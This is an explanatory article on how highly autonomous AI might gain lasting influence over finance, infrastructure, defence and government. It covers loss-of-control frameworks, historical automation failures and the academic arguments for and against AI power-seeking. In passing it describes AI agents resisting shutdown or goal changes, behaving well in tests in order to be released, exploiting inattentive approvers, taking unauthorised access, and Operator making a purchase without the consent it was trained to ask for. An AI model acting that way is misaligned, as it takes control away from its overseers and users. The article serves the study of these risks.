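# Long-term risks from highly autonomous AI in finance, infrastructure, defence and government

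## What it means for an AI system to hold influence over a critical domain

Long-term risk from highly autonomous AI is the possibility that AI systems gain lasting influence over finance, infrastructure, defence or government, and that people cannot take it back. "Highly autonomous" means that a system pursues a broad task for a long time and makes consequential choices with little or no human review. The four areas are critical domains because a failure in any of them does wide harm. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised the concern that people could lose control of machines, and researchers still disagree about whether and how it would happen. Some expect capable systems to seek such influence. Others expect people to hand it over for ordinary commercial and military reasons, or expect institutions to keep it however capable the systems become.

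A system has influence over a domain when its outputs regularly determine what happens there. A spam filter has influence over an inbox, but this is not a concern because the owner can turn the filter off and read everything. Influence becomes a concern when the domain is critical and people can no longer realistically turn the system off.

### One model, three arrangements

Large banks pay one another through settlement systems such as Fedwire in the United States and CHAPS in the United Kingdom, which move each payment in real time. A bank needs money at the central bank to make these payments, and it gets that money by pledging collateral, which is costly to tie up. The bank's cash manager therefore delays payments that can wait and funds them with money coming in from other banks. If she keeps too little money available, delays spread from bank to bank, and in the extreme case the whole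 system gridlocks.

In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave simplified versions of her job to o3, an OpenAI language model built for step-by-step reasoning. In one scenario, the model had $10 to spend, two $1 payments waiting, and some chance that an urgent $10 payment would arrive in the next period. It held back the small payments. Its answers stayed consistent when the researchers changed the probabilities and scaled up the amounts, but became slightly less consistent as they added constraints. The researchers mostly typed the scenarios into a prompt, so no money moved and no other bank's agent reacted. In the journal version, Aldasoro and Desai ask only whether such models can "assist with" the work.

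Suppose a bank adopts an AI model to help manage its payments. At first the model only provides decision support. It monitors the payment queue and recommends what to send, and the cash manager decides. A year later, it releases routine payments itself but needs her approval for large ones. Later still, it sets the day's liquidity and the order of payments on its own, while she reads a log and can shut it down.

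In the second and third arrangements, the model has become part of an AI agent, a system that plans and takes a series of actions with tools, without a person approving each step. The model doesn't have to become more capable for this to happen. Capability is how well a system performs a task. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It sorts agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer, and treats the choice among these roles as a design decision. A very capable system may have to ask before every step, while one that can only do arithmetic may run unattended all night. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for companies, makes the same distinction by having an organisation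 rate what an agent can do and then decide separately how much it may do alone.

The two do affect each other in practice, because a better model makes supervision look like a waste of time. Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, studied millions of interactions with its systems. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but differently. It is doubtful how far this applies to a bank, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit and the data include little financial work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development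 but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering made up nearly half of the agents' tool calls through Anthropic's public interface, and finance at most a few per cent.

Human oversight is the ability of people to understand, correct and stop a system in time. Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee it. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers lose interest and sign whatever appears, and that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit this to get risky actions approved. For payments, the hard part is acting in time. A cash manager who reads the log at four o'clock can see exactly what happened at ten, but by then the money is at another bank. Some loss of oversight is also inherent in greater autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes any higher level of autonomy as involving less frequent or weaker outside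 direction.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

How much harm the model could do depends heavily on where the bank puts it and what the bank connects it to. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, built a framework on this. They chose it partly because researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let a system escape control, or at what level, whereas anyone can check what a system has access to. The framework has three parts:

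- Deployment context is the intended use together with the specific environment. A model that transcribes old documents for an army and a model that helps the same army select targets share an environment, and only the second is in a high-stakes context.
- Affordances are the environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has available, such as internet access, an email account or the means to run code.
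- Permissions are the authorisations people give a system to use its capabilities through those affordances.

The harm a model's mistake can do depends on what the model is allowed to do. Suppose a bank's payments model treats an uncertain incoming transfer as certain and counts on it to cover payments. If the model only reads last year's records to draft a report for auditors, the result is an embarrassing paragraph. If it can read the live payment queue, it gives the cash manager bad advice, which she may catch. If it can release payments up to a low daily cap, the bank runs short by at most the cap. Without the cap, the bank may be unable to make an urgent payment that afternoon. If many banks run the same model with the same flaw, they could all run short together, each waiting for money from the others. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) argues more generally that the effect on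 the financial system depends on how firms embed and connect their agents as well as on how intelligent the models are.

Affordances and permissions are easy to confuse. If a model's connection can send payments but a rule limits it to reading balances, the model has the affordance to send payments but not the permission. Whether the rule holds depends on what enforces it. OpenAI trained its web agent Operator to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. In a case that Stix and colleagues cite, a user told Operator to find the cheapest option for an item, and it bought one without asking. The consent requirement existed only as a trained habit, and Operator was still able to buy things. To make a payment cap hold, a bank would have to put it in the payment software, outside the model.

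They therefore advise granting a system only the affordances and permissions that its task needs. They also recognise that this may not last, because every restriction makes the system less useful and competitive pressure pushes against it. They expect society to drift towards what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which systems have enough access and capability that a single malfunction could end in loss of control.

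### How much control, and for how long

Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The phrase covers anything from a chatbot that ignores a rule to human extinction, so Stix and colleagues divide it into degrees based on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun.

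| Degree | What happens | In the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | The agent sends a few payments against instructions and staff disconnect it |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and costly but possible to contain | Agents at many banks block settlement for days and resist removal |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as extinction | None: payments alone do not reach this far |

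Stix and colleagues consider deviation too minor to count as loss of control. They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at an economic loss of about $1.4 billion, a figure they took from a 2011 United States assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation.

A review of 130 works found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but economic impact could be estimated for only 12, of which eight were classed as bounded and four as strict. The same estimate was used as a proxy for both severity and persistence, so every point has equal values on the two axes, and the graph cannot show a disaster that is brief or a mild condition that is permanent. The scale is logarithmic, with $1 at zero and $550 trillion at 100. The threshold is 62, and the least costly plotted scenario, at $30 billion, scores about 71. Even a bank agent that lost $1 million would score about 41.

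The vocabulary is useful, but the graph is weak evidence about what could happen, and Stix and colleagues do not claim to estimate likelihoods. The graph also misses the case that matters most for lasting influence. If a model runs a payments desk competently for ten years, until nobody can run it without the model, there is no loss to price. Stix and colleagues excluded disempowerment, a lasting decline in people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes, because it was too uncertain for their method.

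Other definitions differ on whether control can be regained. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and does not specify whether the loss must be permanent. Read literally, this includes a payments agent that ignores its cap for an hour, although Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, limits the term to cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition had used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The difference between costly and impossible matters enough for planning a response that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole classification on it. *Strengthening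 Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds in industry safety frameworks for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that most of this literature leaves control undefined. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. In a payments gridlock, for example, banks cannot pay even though no AI system is in charge. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant and at what level. A bank's directors may still control its strategy after its payments staff have lost control of the payment queue.

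### Four routes to influence

An AI system could come to hold influence over a critical domain by delegation, dependence, persuasion or unauthorised access.

An AI system can gain influence openly through delegation, when people give it the authority to decide or act in their place. A bank does this when it lets a model release payments. People can revoke that authority, at least formally.

Dependence on an AI system makes its authority hard to revoke. A bank that has delegated cash management to a model may have lost the staff who knew how to order payments by hand, and it may hold less cash because the model manages it so tightly. Dependence can also grow without any formal delegation. A cash manager who still signs every payment but has accepted every recommendation for three years may no longer be able to do the job unaided. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over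 contrary evidence or one's own judgement, could cause this without anyone choosing it.

An AI system can gain influence by persuading the people who hold authority. Bengio and colleagues define persuasion as the ability to convince others to take certain actions or hold certain beliefs. The payments model might produce such convincing arguments for a higher cap that the risk committee grants one. That could happen because the arguments are good, or because the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers and users did not intend. The two cases may look the same to the committee.

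An AI system can gain unauthorised access to tools by using credentials it has come across or by exploiting a flaw in the software. Agents did this in several incidents in 2026.

Researchers call loss of control "passive" when people delegate to and come to rely on systems they can no longer follow, and "active" when a system evades or opposes oversight. Gaining influence through unauthorised access is mostly active, while persuasion can be either. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties that active loss of control would require, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, but did not cover the passive pathways. They assessed whether each test measured what it was meant to measure and whether the result would carry over to real use. They graded the evidence "weakly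 plausible" overall, which reflects its quality and direction and is not a probability. No study scored high on carrying over to real use, and the systems tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

Misalignment matters less when an AI system gains influence passively, as people come to depend on it. Uuk and colleagues treat misalignment and control as separate issues, because a misaligned system may stay under control if the safeguards around it are good enough. Conversely, an aligned system can still reduce human control. For example, a payments model that does exactly what a bank intends can still leave the bank unable to operate without it.

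### The claim, and what it leaves out

The claim examined here is that highly autonomous AI could gain influence over a critical domain by one or more of these routes, and that people would then be unable to take it back without extreme losses. The two parts of this claim need separate evidence. For example, wide adoption of AI agents in banking would show that their influence was growing, but not whether banks could reverse it.

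Ordinary accidents are a separate problem. If the model misreads an invoice and pays it twice, the bank recovers the money and fixes the fault. Bengio and colleagues class such failures as reliability problems, distinct from loss of control, which they say would require much greater capabilities and sophisticated use of them against oversight. Misuse is also separate, because when a fraudster tricks the payments agent with a forged message, or a trader instructs it to move a market, a person holds the influence and the AI system is the instrument. Both accidents and misuse are still dangerous, since *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) warns that a manipulated or misconfigured agent can move real assets quickly.

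These categories overlap. Stix and colleagues include malfunctions without misalignment among the possible triggers of a loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues note that someone could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape human control. The cause of an event therefore does not settle whether it falls under the claim, and what people can still do afterwards is a better guide. If a bank can disconnect its agent on Friday and clear Monday's payments without it, the event was an accident or a fraud, however large the loss.

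## Automation in nuclear warning, power grids and markets before AI agents, 1979 to 2012

Governments, utilities and trading firms relied on automated systems in critical domains decades before AI agents existed. Some of those systems failed, and official inquiries reconstructed the failures almost minute by minute. These cases show how people can lose the ability to understand or stop a machine in time. They are not evidence about whether an AI system would seek influence, because the machines followed fixed rules.

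Wiener described this problem in 1960, in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argued that a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it is doing well enough to object, so people cannot always correct a machine just because they built it, as they often assumed. He concluded that if people cannot interrupt a machine, they should be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He was thinking of machines that learn, including ones that might help to fight a nuclear war, but the argument applies to any machine that acts faster than its supervisors can check.

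### Two nuclear false alarms

NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, has a complex inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado where it watches for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines in a mass Soviet attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for President Jimmy Carter, traced the display to a test scenario that had entered the live warning system by mistake. The computers automatically sent the same warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

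Officers did not have to rely on that display. Warning satellites and radars also reported directly to other command centres, and they showed no launches. Staff at the headquarters of the bomber force and in the Pentagon noticed the contradiction within a minute, and an emergency conference judged the warning false in less than six. (The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes.)

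By then, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former White House aide, which describes how the warning reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski heard by phone that 250 missiles were coming, and then that it was 2,200. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other sensors showed nothing. Brzezinski believed that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so checking the warning could take as long as deciding how to respond.

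NORAD never fully explained the failure. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce it, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for it. After the alarm it got a test facility away from the mountain, and GAO expected this to prevent a repeat (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981).

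The next false alarms, in June 1980, came from a faulty 46-cent chip that put the digit 2 in place of some zeros in routine messages about how many missiles were in flight. Bomber crews started their engines. Engineers then changed the software to recognise the error, but the new software did not catch it immediately when it recurred three days later, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

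The best-known Soviet false alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how a computer that processed satellite data reported one missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later, and automatically passed the warning up the chain of command. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. They could also look at the satellite's own picture, which did not show the launches. Petrov reported the alarm as false less than five minutes after it began, according to the blog post *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (Daily Kos, 2013). A Soviet commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

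Podvig thinks popular accounts exaggerate when they say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Several command centres stood between Petrov and any decision, and the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig calls a catastrophic outcome "extremely unlikely", but warns that the Soviet record consists mostly of memoirs and interviews.

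Petrov doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Podvig finds that operators generally distrusted Soviet warning equipment. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an automatic order to go on alert, and only one obeyed. Operators supervised these systems well partly because they knew the systems were unreliable. Petrov would have had less reason to question the satellites if they had been right every time for ten years.

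### The 2003 blackout

Operators of a power grid cannot watch every line and power station at once, so they depend on software that alerts them when something changes. That software stalled at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003, and the operators' screens gave no sign that it had stopped.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes what happened after the alarm program stalled. The main server failed at 14:41, and its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw that all its processes were running. The alarms still did not work, but the staff did not check them with the control room. On the control room wall, some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew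 a flat line at the last valid reading.

Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. None was carrying more than its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The operators were unaware of this, although people kept phoning them with signs of trouble. When a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly shut off at 14:27, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because his own system did not show it. The control room did not tell the computer staff that the alarms had failed until 15:42.

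Automation bias probably played a part here. In a 1999 study using a simulated flight task, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick distinguished two kinds of error. People commit an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not alert them to it. The Ohio operators made errors of omission, partly because nobody had told them that the alarms had failed, but the dismissed phone call is harder to excuse. Researchers have since looked for automation bias in national security decisions.

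In the blackout of 14 August 2003, operators could not see the problem for almost two hours, and then it spread too fast for them to act. At 16:05:57 another major line shut off, and power surged onto lines that could not carry it. From about 16:10:36, automatic equipment disconnected lines and power stations across the region within seconds of one another to protect them from damage. By 16:12 the Northeast had broken up into separate electrical islands, and the cascade ended. The blackout cut power to an area with about 50 million people, in some parts for four days, and cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion.

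The grid in those last minutes was tightly coupled, meaning that its parts were connected so directly that a failure spread before anyone could intervene. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that some systems are also complex, meaning that small faults combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand at the time. He expected systems with both properties to have serious accidents however careful the staff were, so he called such accidents "normal". Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact, as FirstEnergy's backup server did when it copied the fault.

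NERC, the grid's own standards body, explained the blackout differently. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames decisions that the people and organisations involved could have made differently. That is a reasonable account of how the blackout began, since FirstEnergy could have foreseen that trees would grow and trimmed them. Perrow's account fits the spread better, because even better-trained operators could have done very little once the cascade was under way.

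### The Flash Crash

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, with markets already nervous about Greek debt, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. The program set its pace of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". A similar sale within the past year had taken account of price and time and involved some manual trading. According to The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, the first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took five hours to sell. This time the program sold about 35,000 in less than 14 minutes, roughly ten times as fast.

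The rule made some sense, because high volume usually means there are many buyers, so a large seller can trade faster without moving the price much. But many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon sold the contracts on, often to one another. This raised the volume without adding buyers who would keep the contracts, so the program sold more.

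Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price of the futures fell about 3%, and the fall spread to shares as other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares against them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they began with. People at trading desks could see prices collapsing but didn't know why, and many firms stopped trading while they tried to find out, which left even fewer buyers.

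Another automatic system, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, stopped the fall at 2:45:28 by halting trading in the futures for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The pause was far too short for a person to diagnose anything, but it was long enough for buyers to return, and the futures began to recover. The original sell program was still running several minutes later, while prices rose.

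On May 6, 2010, stock indices that were already down more than 4% on the day fell another 5% to 6% in minutes and then rebounded, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), a report by the staffs of the two US market regulators. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, a loss of $1 trillion in market value according to CNNMoney (2010). Some shares briefly traded at a penny. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

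Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the business did not accept the official explanation. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders. The dispute over what started the fall matters less for the question of human oversight, because on either account the fall was over before anyone could have understood it.

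### Knight Capital

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), one of the two regulators, responded in 2010 with circuit breakers for individual shares. If the price of a large company's shares moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in them paused for five minutes. The SEC also adopted a rule that required brokers to have controls to catch erroneous orders before they reached the market.

Software failed at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, but a technician missed one server. The new code used a signal that had once switched on an old function, and the missed server still had that function. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted how many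 shares it had already bought or sold. Without that count, the old function could not detect when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more orders to the exchanges.

The system made about 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. This left Knight with billions of dollars in unwanted shares and a loss of more than $460 million. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm had not set these up as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they came in. Once trading began, staff could see that something was badly wrong but could not identify the cause. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too.

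The staff had forty-five minutes, far longer than the five seconds in Chicago, and could have disconnected the system before investigating. Instead they tried to repair it while it was running, and it moved so fast that every mistaken guess cost millions of dollars. The firm needed a $400 million rescue within days and merged with a competitor the next year.

### Were the failures contained?

A more reassuring reading is that all of these failures ended, most of them quickly, and that people then fixed the causes. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, took this view of the 1979 failure in the memo that Odom and colleagues passed on. He found it reassuring that the design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes", and that the system corrected errors before they could cascade. NORAD launched ten fighters in November 1979 but none in June 1980. Congress made grid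 reliability rules mandatory in 2005. Stock exchanges still use circuit breakers, and researchers have proposed similar safeguards for AI trading agents.

Nobody permanently lost control of a missile force, a power grid or a stock market, so in that sense all of these events were accidents. A blackout that reached 50 million people was hardly contained, but the power did come back. The Soviet leadership also declined to give automated systems more control. According to Podvig, officials in the 1980s discussed letting a reserve command post order retaliation automatically if the leadership was dead, but the idea lacked support and the system never operated that way.

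This record is less reassuring as a forecast, because the fixes mostly addressed the previous failure. A separate test computer could not prevent a chip from failing, and the rules that followed the Flash Crash did not prevent Knight's losses. Circuit breakers can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 they paused trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder for traders to work out what many funds were worth. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that defence officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes when the fault lay in the design of the warning system. He adds that the same false alarms could have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

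The comparison with AI agents is also limited because none of these machines planned or adapted to being stopped. When the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds, the fund's program did not look for another place to sell. Knight's servers did nothing to prevent people from disconnecting them. These interventions were enough because the machines had no response to them. An AI agent that tried other ways to complete its task when people blocked the first would be harder to stop. It might also avoid some of these failures, since an agent able to reason about its instructions could notice that prices were collapsing and ask whether to keep selling.

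## The argument that capable systems would seek control, from 2008

Since 2008, several researchers have argued that, unlike the machines that failed between 1979 and 2012, a sufficiently capable AI system would try to stop people from switching it off, even if its developers had given it a harmless goal. A system cannot work towards its goal once people switch it off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to stay on, even if it has no malice or survival instinct.

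### Means that serve almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless someone deliberately counteracts them. He began by observing that a system with goals does better if it understands how it works and improves itself. As it improves, it would tend to turn its goals into a utility function, which scores every outcome by how good it is. It would also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as systems that would try to change their own utility functions.

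Suppose a bank's payments agent has the goal of settling each day's payments as cheaply as possible. Access to more accounts, a higher payment cap and no interruptions would all help it do this, though none of them is its goal. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a far more extreme case, in which an agent assigned to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet, and everyone on it, into computers.

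In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the argument into two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. If that is true, greater intelligence alone will not make a system benevolent. The second, instrumental convergence, is that very different final goals give agents reason to seek the same means. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power.

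Keeping one's goals unchanged is the least obvious item. If people rewrite the payments agent's goal tonight, nobody will be pursuing the old goal tomorrow, so an agent that cares about the old goal has a reason to resist. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this on the grounds that an agent that gives up a goal makes no mistake about means and ends, because it no longer has the goal it would be failing to serve.

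Bostrom combined the two claims in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a superintelligent system (one far more intelligent than people) is unlikely to share human goals unless someone designs it to, and that whatever its goals are, it has reason to gather resources and remove threats. People might be a threat, and they are made of matter it could use. Bostrom saw in this the outlines of an argument that the "default outcome" of building such a system is existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

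### A theorem about keeping options open

Critics replied that this argument attributes human ambitions to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter mathematically. They used a standard model in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states, and a reward function sets the reward it collects in each one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible.

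Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads to state A, where it stays forever. The other leads to a hub, from which it can go to B, C or D and stay there forever. The rewards for these four end states are drawn at random from the same distribution. If the agent maximises its average reward over a very long time, the moment it spends in the hub makes no difference, so it should head for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so going to A is optimal one time in four and going to the hub three times in four.

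Now suppose state A is shutdown. The agent avoids shutdown three times in four, although nobody gave it a preference for staying on. If staying on led to 99 possible end states instead of three, it would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by how much reward an agent could collect from a state on average across many reward functions:

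POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent cares about the distant future. If the rewards in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, A has a power of 0.5, because the agent has to take whatever reward is there. The hub has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such rewards.

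The theorem does not need random rewards. Suppose A is worth 10 and B, C and D are worth 3, 2 and 1, so the agent should accept shutdown. Those four numbers can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. A gets the 10 in six of them, and B, C or D gets it in the other 18. The general result compares sets of long-run outcomes, which can be end states or loops. Whatever the starting rewards, if one set contains a relabelled copy of another, and the agent's other options do not overlap with either, the larger set is optimal under at least as many reassignments as the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, including many that look nothing like the game's own score.

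The theorem proves less than Bostrom concluded. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

It also covers only optimal policies, and in any complicated setting, training produces policies that fall short of optimal. Turner and colleagues accept this limit but expect their main conclusions to carry over, because researchers are trying to bring trained policies closer to optimal ones. That reply is only partly convincing. If the developers' rewards are 10, 3, 2 and 1, better training makes the agent more likely to accept shutdown. Getting closer to optimal is dangerous only if the rewards are wrong or the system learns to pursue something else.

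### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith turned the informal argument into a list of premises and gave each a probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which he wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The paper concerns systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably accurately what they could do by gaining power over people.

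Each probability in the table covers the period up to 2070 and assumes that the premises above it are true. The last column gives the product of the probabilities up to and including that row.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
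| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore arrived at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Much of the dispute is over the third premise, about difficulty. Developers need to build a system that does not seek power in the situations it will actually meet, with the capabilities and access it actually has, not one that would never seek power under any circumstances. Carlsmith thought this might be fairly easy, since developers can train heavily against any power-seeking they observe and can keep limits on a system after release. But a system might behave well in tests because it aims to be released. Companies might also release a system they have doubts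 about because it is profitable or because a competitor is about to release one.

Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise reflects how far a trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is from the disempowerment of humanity. Governments and companies would have time to react, particularly if capabilities grew gradually. But the systems causing the damage would, by assumption, be working against their efforts. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

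Halving any one of the six probabilities halves the result, to about 2.6%, if the others stay the same. But a change in one would often change others. Someone who came to believe that safe systems are easy to build would probably also expect fewer disasters and better recovery from them. Halving the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth premises together gives about 0.6%. Someone who is certain that the systems will be built by 2070, and changes nothing else, gets 7.9%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

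The 5% is best read as one careful person's judgement. Carlsmith asks readers not to give the numbers much weight, and says that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also doubts his position because he mostly discusses the subject with people who already worry about it, and because predictions this specific usually turn out wrong. Still, the total does not seem to result only from splitting the argument into six steps, because a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about 5%. The estimate leaves out influence that AI systems gain without seeking power, for example because people hand it to them.

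### Would they actually pursue it?

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom goes from saying that something would help with many goals to saying that many agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the second claim does not follow from the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even an agent that does pursue power may want only a moderate amount. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is what a prediction of takeover requires.

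Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, tested the claim in *Instrumental divergence* (2024), granting Bostrom that a superintelligent agent would have desires and that, without careful design, they would amount to a random draw from all possible desires. He concluded that in a single decision between two options, such desires are equally likely to favour either one. If the agent must choose between calculating more digits of π and taking humanity apart for materials, random desires give no reason to expect one more than the other.

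Gallow did find some biases when the agent has more options or makes several decisions in a row. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results, to preserve its desires (as Bostrom said), and to choose actions that leave it more choices later. He found no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking. The biases can also be small. In his example of the bias towards predictable results, the agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

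Gallow's result is compatible with the three-in-four result for the hub. The hub wins because it leads to further choices, and Gallow also finds a bias towards such options. The disagreement is over whether having more choices amounts to having power over people. An agent whose only aim is to bring someone milk quickly would waste time by hoarding resources first. Disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer others to interact with.

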